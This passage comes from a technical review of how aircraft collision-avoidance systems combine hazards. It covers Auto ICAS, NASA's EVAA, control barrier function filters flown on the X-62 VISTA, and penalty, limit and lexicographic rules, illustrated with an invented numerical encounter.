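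The test pilot, Jameel Janjua, said the team was trying to force a choice between the aircraft and the ground, and that the smart decision was to avoid both. The system didn't have to prioritise either hazard, because there was a manoeuvre that avoided both. Norris gives no rule for an encounter where no such manoeuvre exists. The developers could have produced the same flight path by discarding every manoeuvre that hits terrain and scoring the rest, which would put avoiding the ground first, or by scoring both hazards together, so the test doesn't distinguish between these designs.

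Norris also saw a drawback of the cautious rule about overlapping cones. In one crossing test, the system activated, but neither jet manoeuvred because they were already inside each other's exclusion zones. On the other hand, the system did not activate during a series of mock gun attacks, including one in which the jets came within 375 ft of each other.

In an undated account, AFRL says that one technical gap still prevents Auto ICAS from entering service and that closing it will take more development and flight tests.

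### Ranking hazards by consequence

NASA has gone further towards an explicit ranking with its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which runs a separate monitor for each hazard, including terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to a single "mother of all" monitor because they are more robust and easier to verify.

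Each monitor can send a request for a manoeuvre, along with the consequence of ignoring it. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the most severe consequence. Its rules determine when safety takes priority over the mission and when protecting human life takes priority over saving the aircraft.

Ranking outcomes by consequence works well when the consequences differ. A drone forced to choose should cross a boundary rather than hit a tower, and hit the ground rather than an airliner, although a planner with equal penalties for the last two would not favor either. But on a crewed jet, a terrain strike and a mid-air collision can both kill the pilot, so the choice must also depend on how likely each event is.

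Descriptions of the Moral Compass differ on whether it considers likelihood. Hook and Skoog state in their diagram only that it selects the highest consequence, while Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents* says it chooses by "weighing the odds of safety". The difference matters less if each monitor acts only when its hazard is almost certain, as Auto GCAS does.

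Giving control to one monitor has the same weakness as FastMDP's largest-penalty rule. Unless the monitor in control also checks for the other hazards, its manoeuvre may steer the aircraft into one of them. NASA slides show a flight test of such a conflict, in which a drone following waypoints met both a no-fly zone and a 600 ft obstacle. According to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, the later version of EVAA also resolved priority conflicts between hazards, but the pandemic moved its testing from aircraft to simulators.

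A separate NASA design by Ancel and Johnson (2022) also monitors several classes of hazard independently of the autopilot. When the risk is too high, it chooses from the available contingencies and can change the autopilot's mode.

### Learning to avoid the ground

*An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at Turkish Aerospace, returns to using a reward, training a neural network to fly a simulated jet trainer with its ailerons and elevator. Software uses a terrain map to calculate how far each beam in a grid of imaginary laser beams would travel ahead of the aircraft before hitting the ground. The network receives these distances instead of the map.

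| Reward term | Value |
|---|---|
| Hitting terrain | −250 |
| Negative g beyond the −2 g limit | −250 |
| Perfect performance | Up to +250 |
| Level flight | Rewarded only if no collision is detected within 10 seconds |

The last rule ranks the hazards by removing the aircraft's reward for holding its wings level while a mountain is in the way. Aziz and Wei similarly remove their air taxis' speed reward during a conflict.

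The terrain penalty is still small. Suppose one escape is certain to earn 200, while another earns 250 if it works but has probability $p$ of ending in a crash. Ignoring discounting, the second is worth $250(1-p) - 250p$, which is more than 200 whenever $p$ is below 10%. No air force would accept a crash risk that high for a slightly tidier recovery. The equal penalties for a crash and for excessive negative g are also questionable. If either event ends the training flight, overstressing the aircraft scores no better than hitting the ground.

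The team started its training flights between 750 and 2,000 m from a collision, with the aircraft banked and pitched down by varying amounts. A single beam was too narrow to show an escape route. A grid of 15 beams helped, and increasing it to 25 made little difference. The best version used 256 beams and condensed them with a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Adding a memory of earlier observations did not help.

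The paper concludes that AI significantly improves ground avoidance, but it gives no success rate, number of test flights or comparison with a conventional system. Its evidence is approval from the company's own experts and graphs from a simulated rescue. It also doesn't count nuisance interventions. At 200 m/s, the aircraft covers 2 km in the 10-second detection period, and a pilot flying low through hills will often have terrain that close ahead. If the network took control each time, it would fail Auto GCAS's second priority. The study shows that a network can learn to pull away from terrain, but gives little reason to trust it in place of Auto GCAS.

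### Changing a command as little as possible

Auto GCAS takes full control for a few seconds. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It starts from a safety function $h$, which is positive when the aircraft is within a limit and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, $h$ is the height above it. The filter then solves

$$\min_u \; |u - u_{\text{pilot}}|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

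Here $u_{\text{pilot}}$ is the pilot's command, $u$ is the command the aircraft receives, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its margin. The filter leaves the pilot's command unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does.

Suppose the pilot could command vertical speed directly, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 per second.

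| Height above the limit | Fastest descent allowed | Pilot commands 80 ft/s down | Pilot commands 20 ft/s down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 100 ft/s | 80 ft/s | 20 ft/s |
| 500 ft | 50 ft/s | 50 ft/s | 20 ft/s |
| 100 ft | 10 ft/s | 10 ft/s | 10 ft/s |
| 0 ft | 0 ft/s | 0 ft/s | 0 ft/s |

The aircraft slows its descent as it nears the limit and never crosses it. The condition contains no goal value, so the limit holds regardless of any reward.

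A real jet can't change its vertical speed instantly. It may be 100 ft above the limit and diving so fast that no pull-up can save it, even though $h$ is still positive. The filter therefore needs a safety function that also accounts for recovery.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get one by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the jet's current state. For their tests this was a level 180-degree turn. In slightly simplified form, their safety function is the smallest margin along that path:

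$$h_I(x) = \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(\text{state after } t \text{ seconds of the backup manoeuvre}\big)$$

The full version also requires the manoeuvre to end in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe. When $h_I$ is at least zero, the backup manoeuvre will work if the filter starts it now. Auto GCAS makes a similar test with its recovery path.

Their filter, called Guardrails, doesn't search for the nearest safe command, which would take too much computation with this safety function. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

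$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot has control, while at the limit $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has control. The constant $\beta$ sets how close the jet can get before the filter has much effect.

Blending is simpler, but it may change a command more than necessary. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the backup commands 1 g, a pilot who pulls 3 g to climb away from the altitude limit gets only 1.4 g at first. The full pull would have been safe, so a filter that searched for the nearest safe command would have left it unchanged. In flight, $\lambda$ fell quickly once the pilot turned away from a limit, so this effect was probably brief.

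### The VISTA flights

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. They believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a pilot tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 g and 4 g | The filter kept its commands within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
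| Altitude between 18,700 ft and 22,700 ft | The jet stayed within the limits but bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against them |
| A geofence, the boundary of a closed area | The jet turned to fly alongside it and stayed out while the pilot tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds |
| Geofence, minimum altitude and load together | The jet respected the geofence and altitude limits throughout a 10-minute test, again with slight excesses in load |

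Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, so they evidently don't count the small excesses in load as failures. These occurred because Guardrails limits the commanded load, and the real jet's response is more complicated than the model assumes. Lowering the commanded limit slightly would fix this. The bobbing is harder to remove without giving the pilot less control near the limits. The filter also began to act further from the minimum altitude than the researchers wanted, which would be a nuisance on a low-level mission.

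To combine several limits, Guardrails uses only the smallest margin:

$$h(x) = \min_i h_i(x)$$

This resembles FastMDP's largest-penalty rule but doesn't hide hazards in the same way, because if the smallest margin is at least zero, all the others are too. The units still matter because they determine how early $\lambda$ starts to rise for each limit. The researchers converted the distance to the geofence into a time to collision, so comparing it with a margin in feet depends on how they scaled the two.

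The limits also constrain one another, so adding or tightening one can make a previously safe position unsafe. In one combined test, the jet banked to 75 degrees to avoid the geofence. Holding altitude at that angle takes $1/\cos 75° \approx 3.9$ g, which leaves almost no margin under the 4 g limit for stopping a descent. With a 3 g limit, the jet could bank to only about 70 degrees in a level turn. The turn would need more room, so the filter would have to start it earlier.

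The tests are convincing evidence that such a filter can work on a fast jet with an uncooperative pilot, but much weaker evidence about how reliable it is. Fourteen successes in 14 independent trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. The altitude limit was an imaginary level surface thousands of feet above the ground, and none of the tests included a terrain map or an intruder.

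### When two recoveries conflict

A filter's safety depends on its model and its backup. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from the model. The VISTA model treats the jet as a point, ignores wind and leaves out changes in airspeed, although the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. A slower jet can turn more tightly but may be unable to pull as many g, so a backup that works in the model might fail in flight.

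The filter's guarantee also holds only if the aircraft starts in a state from which the backup can recover it. If an intruder appears suddenly or the terrain map is wrong, the aircraft may already be outside those states. A planner with soft penalties can still rank its options when all of them are bad, which was Bertram and colleagues' argument for using such penalties among buildings.

Suppose a jet is 400 ft above rising ground and another jet is descending towards it. The ground filter commands a climb, while the air filter commands a nose-down push or a level turn. Each filter may have a valid recovery from its own hazard even if no single manoeuvre avoids both. If one filter's output passes through the other, the second filter determines the final command, so its hazard takes priority even if nobody intended that.

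A better design checks a single backup manoeuvre against both hazards and acts while that manoeuvre can still avoid both. Singletary and colleagues suggest a step towards this, with a backup manoeuvre that evades nearby aircraft and a safety function that includes the distance between them. The VISTA tests already used one backup, a level turn, to respect both the geofence and the altitude limits. Another jet is harder to handle because it moves, unlike a geofence. To guarantee an escape, the filter must either allow for everything that jet might do or rely on it to cooperate by datalink. Allowing for everything would make the filter intervene early and often in the close manoeuvring that fighter pilots train for, and they would probably switch it off.

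## One encounter scored under different combining rules

The systems described so far differ in their aircraft, traffic and sensors as well as in how they combine hazards, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the combining rule. This section instead applies different rules to the same encounter, which is invented, as are all its numbers. An aircraft is flying towards its goal over rising ground, and an intruder is approaching at about the same height. The aircraft can hold its course, climb or descend.

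| Manoeuvre | Goal value | NMAC probability | Terrain-strike probability | Altitude-breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 75 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Descend | 90 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.30 |

The climb costs the most progress. The descent gets furthest from the intruder but takes the aircraft close to the ground.

### Adding the penalties

Suppose the penalties are 10,000 for a terrain strike, 1,000 for an NMAC and 10 for flying below the minimum altitude. The descent has an expected penalty of 20 + 1 + 3 = 24. Subtracting each manoeuvre's expected penalty from its goal value gives 90 for holding, 72 for climbing and 66 for descending, so the aircraft holds its course despite a 1% chance of an NMAC.

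Bertram and colleagues write in their New York study that FastMDP avoids collisions because they make the collision penalty outweigh any possible reward. In this encounter, the NMAC penalty is ten times the largest goal value, but the aircraft still doesn't avoid the intruder, because a 1% risk lowers its score by only 10 points. The argument is stronger for FastMDP because it doesn't use probabilities.

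Suppose the designer decides that a 1% chance of an NMAC is too high and raises the NMAC penalty to 5,000. The scores become 50, 60 and 62, and the aircraft descends towards the terrain. The change reduces the NMAC probability from 0.010 to 0.001 but introduces a 0.002 probability of hitting the ground.

Between these two settings there is a narrow range in which the aircraft climbs:

| NMAC penalty | Choice |
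|---|---|
| Below about 3,570 | Hold |
| About 3,570 to 4,000 | Climb |
| Above 4,000 | Descend |

A designer who tried only 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 would never see the climb selected. The choice at 5,000 is also fragile, because the climb and the descent would score the same if the terrain-strike probability were 0.0022 instead of 0.002.

### The scaling error

If at most one NMAC in ten is a collision, the terrain penalty should be at least ten times the NMAC penalty, but here it is only twice as large. The penalty of 5,000 therefore overweights an NMAC at least fivefold against a terrain strike. Converting the probabilities to actual impacts shows what this does:

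| Manoeuvre | Mid-air collision, at most | Terrain strike | Any impact, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| Climb | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Descend | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |

With the higher penalty, the aircraft switches from a manoeuvre with an impact risk of at most 1 in 1,000 to one with about twice that risk. The designer presumably wanted the climb, which is less than a third as risky as holding.

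Raising both penalties together fixes this. With 5,000 for an NMAC and 50,000 for a terrain strike, the scores are 50, 60 and −18, and the aircraft climbs. As long as the terrain penalty stays ten times the NMAC penalty, the descent can't have the highest score, however large the penalties are, because it has a lower goal value and a higher expected penalty than holding.

A similar mismatch appears in early research on drones. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues assign the same penalty, 1,000, to a collision and to any intrusion into the surrounding 500 ft by 100 ft zone. Turning a direct hit into a pass at 400 ft therefore doesn't reduce the penalty. This did little harm in their study, which measured only NMACs and had no terrain to trade them against. With an added penalty of 1,000 for hitting terrain, the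 policy would have treated a pass at 400 ft as equivalent to hitting a hill.

### Four other rules

With the NMAC penalty still at 5,000 and the terrain penalty back at 10,000, other ways of combining the hazards give different answers.

| Rule | Hold | Climb | Descend | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract all penalties | 50 | 60 | 62 | Descend |
| Subtract only the largest penalty | 50 | 60 | 70 | Descend |
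| Best worst-hazard cost, ignoring the goal | −50 | −15 | −20 | Climb |
| Limits of 0.005 on NMACs and 0.0005 on terrain strikes | NMAC risk too high | Allowed | Terrain risk too high | Climb |
| Lowest terrain risk, then lowest NMAC risk | Ties on terrain, loses on NMACs | Wins | Loses on terrain | Climb |

Subtracting only the largest penalty gives the descent a higher score than addition did, because the rule counts its terrain penalty of 20 and ignores the other 8 points. The same masking affects FastMDP near buildings. Holding and climbing each have only one hazard, so their scores stay the same. Compared with addition, the rule always favours manoeuvres that spread their risk over several hazards.

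The worst-hazard rule also keeps only the largest penalty, but it leaves out the goal value. ACAS X does something similar when it compares intruders. Here the rule chooses the climb because the climb's 25-point loss of progress no longer counts. It would still choose the climb if the goal value fell to zero, so a planner that used this rule at every step might never reach the goal. The rule is also still vulnerable to a scaling error. If the terrain penalty were 5,000, the same as the NMAC penalty, the descent's worst hazard would score only 10 and the rule would choose the descent.

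With limits, the designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between an NMAC and a terrain strike. The descent fails because its terrain risk is four times the limit, whatever penalty the designer gives to NMACs. But someone has to choose the limits, and those limits may rule out every manoeuvre. If the NMAC limit were 0.002, the climb would fail too, and the planner would need a fallback, such as choosing the manoeuvre that exceeds its limits by the smallest factor. Comparing a breach of one limit with a breach of the other again implies an exchange rate.

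A ranking always returns a manoeuvre, but the choice depends heavily on the order. If NMACs came first, the aircraft would descend, because descending has the lowest NMAC probability, 0.001. A strict ranking also lets tiny differences determine the choice. If the climb had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a mast, the aircraft would hold its course instead, despite a 1% chance of an NMAC.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

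The standard theory of limits uses a constrained Markov decision process. Routledge, the publisher of a book on the subject, describes it as a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others within limits. For the invented encounter, with the altitude penalty left inside the goal value, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; V_{\text{goal}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{NMAC}}(\pi) \le 0.005, \quad P_{\text{terrain}}(\pi) \le 0.0005$$

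where $\pi$ is the policy and each $P$ is the probability of the event under that policy. The usual way to solve it is to turn the limits back into penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V_{\text{goal}}(\pi) - \lambda_1\big(P_{\text{NMAC}}(\pi) - 0.005\big) - \lambda_2\big(P_{\text{terrain}}(\pi) - 0.0005\big)$$

The Lagrange multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ act as penalties, but an algorithm finds their values, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. The algorithm raises a multiplier when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit.

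For any set of multipliers, the best value of $\mathcal{L}$ is at least as high as the best value achievable within the limits. The difference between the lowest such bound and the achievable value is the duality gap. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* reports no gap between the two matching linear programs under appropriate conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, provided the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with some margin. Penalties and limits therefore describe the same set of best trade-offs. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues still prefer limits, because there is no simple relation between the size of a penalty and the behaviour it produces.

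This looks like an argument that a well-chosen sum is as good as a set of limits. In the invented encounter, the result is less reassuring. The right multipliers are about 3,571 for an NMAC and 9,571 for a terrain strike. With these, all three manoeuvres score 64.3, and the best policy chooses between them at random:

| Manoeuvre | Share of encounters | Contribution to NMAC probability | Contribution to terrain-strike probability |
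|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 36% | 0.0036 | 0 |
| Climb | 39% | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Descend | 25% | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 100% | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The average goal value is 86.9, compared with 75 for always climbing. (The totals use unrounded figures.) Both limits hold on average, but a quarter of the flights descend, each with four times the permitted terrain risk. The zero-gap proof relies on such mixtures, because it requires every average of two policies to be available as a policy. To make the aircraft climb every time, the designer has to apply the limits to each manoeuvre separately, as in the comparison of rules above. This stricter requirement lowers the goal value by about 12 points here.

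The example also shows that finding the multipliers may not be enough. With these exact penalties all three manoeuvres tie, so a planner could hold every time, instead of using the right mixture, and exceed the NMAC limit. In a simple case from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability meets these requirements, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so.

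One solution is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the system operates, and to train a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input. The long-run averages then provably meet the limits. This could suit a limit on unnecessary alerts, where a few more this week can fairly offset fewer last week. It suits a limit on near mid-air collisions much less well, because after a long run without one, the multiplier would fall and the aircraft would begin to accept more risk.

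The zero-gap result can also fail if the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability could lie anywhere in a range. That example has a gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Designers of collision-avoidance systems seldom know exactly how likely an intruder is to turn, so if they plan for the worst case, they can't assume that some set of penalties will reproduce their limits.

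### Lexicographic ordering

The formal name for ranking objectives is lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend a 1998 algorithm by Gábor and colleagues. Their method learns a separate value function $Q_i$ for each objective and narrows the set of actions one objective at a time:

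$$\Delta_{i+1} = \Big\{ a \in \Delta_i \;:\; Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_i} Q_i(s,a') - \tau \Big\}$$

The set of candidate actions starts with every action. Each step keeps only the actions whose value for the next objective is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best remaining value. In the invented encounter, a tolerance of 0.0005 on the terrain-strike probability removes the descent. The same tolerance on the NMAC probability then removes holding, which leaves the climb. The mast doesn't rule out the climb, because the one-in-a-million difference it makes is far smaller than the tolerance.

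Skalse and colleagues point out that a ranking, unlike a limit, doesn't require the designer to know in advance how much safety is achievable. If every available manoeuvre had a terrain risk of at least 0.001, a limit of 0.0005 would reject them all, while a ranking would keep the safest.

They prove that the method converges to the best policy for the ranking, but only if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which a designer generally can't know beforehand. For larger tolerances, they show that the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.0005 per decision therefore allows a loss of up to 0.05. This bound is almost useless as a guarantee about hitting the ground, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

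Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic about earlier methods. They describe the few existing approaches as heuristics that lack theoretical guarantees because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them, and note that some fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they test on benchmark problems, not aircraft.

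### Sweeping a penalty to see the trade-off

Most designers of collision-avoidance systems have continued to add the penalties together and have looked for good values by trial and error. To do this systematically, a designer can run a sweep, which means solving the problem for a series of penalty values, simulating each resulting policy, and plotting safety against disruption.

Temizer and colleagues did this for a simulated Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that could manoeuvre only vertically. They kept the NMAC cost at 1,000 and varied the largest penalty for vertical speed, which discouraged unnecessary climbs and descents. These are some of the results from 15,000 encounters with the noisy sensor that TCAS uses, together with the results for TCAS itself:

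| Largest vertical-speed penalty | Risk ratio | Mean vertical speed | Mean vertical acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0009 | 13.2 ft/s | 3.1 ft/s² |
| 1.00 | 0.0033 | 4.5 ft/s | 2.2 ft/s² |
| 1.25 | 0.015 | 3.9 ft/s | 2.0 ft/s² |
| 5.00 | 0.078 | 2.0 ft/s | 0.9 ft/s² |
| 30.00 | 0.42 | 1.0 ft/s | 0.2 ft/s² |
| TCAS | 0.061 | 5.1 ft/s | 0.3 ft/s² |

With a penalty of 1.00, the policy had a risk ratio about 18 times lower than that of TCAS and a lower mean vertical speed. But its mean vertical acceleration was about six times higher, enough for airline passengers to notice, because the score didn't penalise acceleration.

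The sweep also shows that the trade-off can be uneven. Raising the penalty from 1.00 to 1.25 cut the mean vertical speed by only 14% but more than quadrupled the risk ratio. The invented encounter has a similar jump in NMAC probability, from 0.010 to 0.003 with no values in between. A full policy usually has a smoother curve because it covers thousands of states that switch at different penalties, but the model used in the sweep had fewer than 7,000 states.

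### A trusted rule underneath the score

Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, combine a sweep with a rule that limits what the optimised policy can do. Their reward for each step is

$$R = -1 + 100\,[\text{at goal}] - 100\,[\text{first deviation}] - \lambda\,[\text{NMAC}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The deviation cost applies only once per encounter, however far the drone turns, because the researchers assume that any departure from the plan could disrupt a schedule or require a person to step in.

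An encounter ends when the drone reaches the goal or has an NMAC, so a drone that has an NMAC also loses the goal reward. If we ignore the step penalty, a first deviation is worthwhile when it lowers the NMAC probability by more than $100/(\lambda + 100)$. This threshold is 50 percentage points when $\lambda$ is 100 and about 0.3 points when $\lambda$ is 31,600, the lowest and highest values in their sweep.

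The policy doesn't steer the drone directly. It chooses a separation distance $D$, from 500 ft to 2,000 ft, and passes it to a simple avoidance rule:

1. List the headings the drone could take.
2. For each heading, calculate how close the aircraft would pass if both flew straight.
3. Discard every heading that passes closer than $D$.
4. Take the remaining heading nearest to the direction of the goal. If none remains, take the one with the largest miss distance.

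A fixed $D$ has to be large to allow for intruders that turn, so the drone often makes unnecessary detours. The optimised policy uses a large $D$ only where it matters and 500 ft in most other states. Sunberg and colleagues argue that if regulators trust the rule for every value of $D$ in the range, they should also trust a policy that only chooses among those values.

The researchers tested three designs in a two-dimensional simulation. The drone flew at 30 m/s towards a goal 1,000 m away, while one intruder flew at 60 m/s and turned at random. They counted deviations over 10,000 encounters, 1,009 of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if the drone had flown straight. They estimated the risk ratio from another 10,000 encounters in which flying straight would always have led to an NMAC.

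| Design | What they varied | Deviations at a risk ratio of 0.05, compared with direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised policy that steers directly | $\lambda$ from 300 to 1,500 | – |
| Trusted rule, with $D$ chosen by the policy | $\lambda$ from 100 to 31,600 | 18% more |
| Trusted rule, with a fixed $D$ | $D$ from 250 m to 500 m | 31% more |

Choosing $D$ by optimisation therefore removed about 10% of the fixed rule's deviations at the same level of safety. The researchers describe the remaining 18% as the trade-off for using a rule that people can trust. The comparison depends on interpolating between points on each curve, but a risk ratio of 0.05 corresponds to about 500 NMACs in the sample, so random error in the risk ratio itself is small.

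In the conference version, Sunberg and colleagues plot the curves on axes running from 2,500 to 5,500 deviations and from about 0.02 to 0.14 in risk ratio. Even 2,500 deviations is about two and a half times the number of encounters that would have ended in an NMAC, so most deviations were unnecessary in hindsight. The intruder turns so erratically that the drone has to act before it can know whether the danger is real.

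The argument for trust has gaps. The rule's prediction holds only if the intruder flies straight, which it doesn't do in the simulation. Approving each value of $D$ separately doesn't show that switching between them is safe. A change in $D$ could move the best heading from one side of the intruder to the other, much as the advice from the early ACAS X tables reversed. The researchers tested the policy with a perfect sensor and on the same intruder model they used to optimise it. They cite earlier work that suggests the policy would cope with other models, but they didn't test this.

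The structure is still useful, because a badly chosen $\lambda$ can't make the drone select a heading that the rule has discarded. The same approach would limit the effect of the scaling error in the invented encounter. If a rule first removed every manoeuvre with a terrain risk above 0.0005, the remaining penalties would add up to 50 for holding and 60 for climbing with an NMAC penalty of 1,000. With an NMAC penalty of 5,000, the totals would be 90 for holding and 72 for climbing. Raising the NMAC penalty would then make the aircraft climb, and no value of it could make the aircraft descend.

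### The cases side by side

The table describes how each main system handles its hazards. The last column lists the main checks, which differ greatly in how much they can show.

| System | Hazards in the score | Combining rule | Hazards kept outside the score | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastMDP for air taxis | Other aircraft | Worst single penalty added to goal value | None; no terrain in the model | Simulation with ten random seeds, compared with two other methods |
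| FastMDP in New York | Other drones, buildings, altitude limits | Largest penalty subtracted from goal value | None, although a separate planner routes drones between buildings | 100 simulated flights; proof for separated penalty regions with no goal |
| ACAS Xa | NMACs, with costs for alerts and reversals | Expected costs added over time; worst intruder decides | Ground, through height limits and a separate terrain-warning system | Large simulations with European encounter data; proofs and model checking on earlier versions |
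| ACAS Xu networks | The same kinds of cost, copied from a table | Same as the table | Terrain | 10 million simulated encounters; solver checks; analysis of aircraft motion, which found NMACs |
| Diffusion policy | NMACs, loss of separation, delay | Penalties added | Aircraft performance and range of flight levels | 1,000 simulated flights at each of three traffic levels |
| Global Hawk policy of Temizer and colleagues | NMACs, vertical speed | Penalties added | None; no terrain in the model | 15,000 simulated encounters for each penalty |
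| Trusted rule of Sunberg and colleagues | NMACs, deviation, delay | Penalties added | Headings predicted to pass too close, when a wider pass exists | 20,000 simulated encounters for each setting |
| Auto GCAS | No score | Recovery starts when predicted clearance reaches the buffer | Terrain | 1,670 automatic recoveries in test flights; 13 pilots saved in service |
| Guardrails | No score | Smallest safety margin decides | Altitude, geofence and load limits | 14 test scenarios over five flights |
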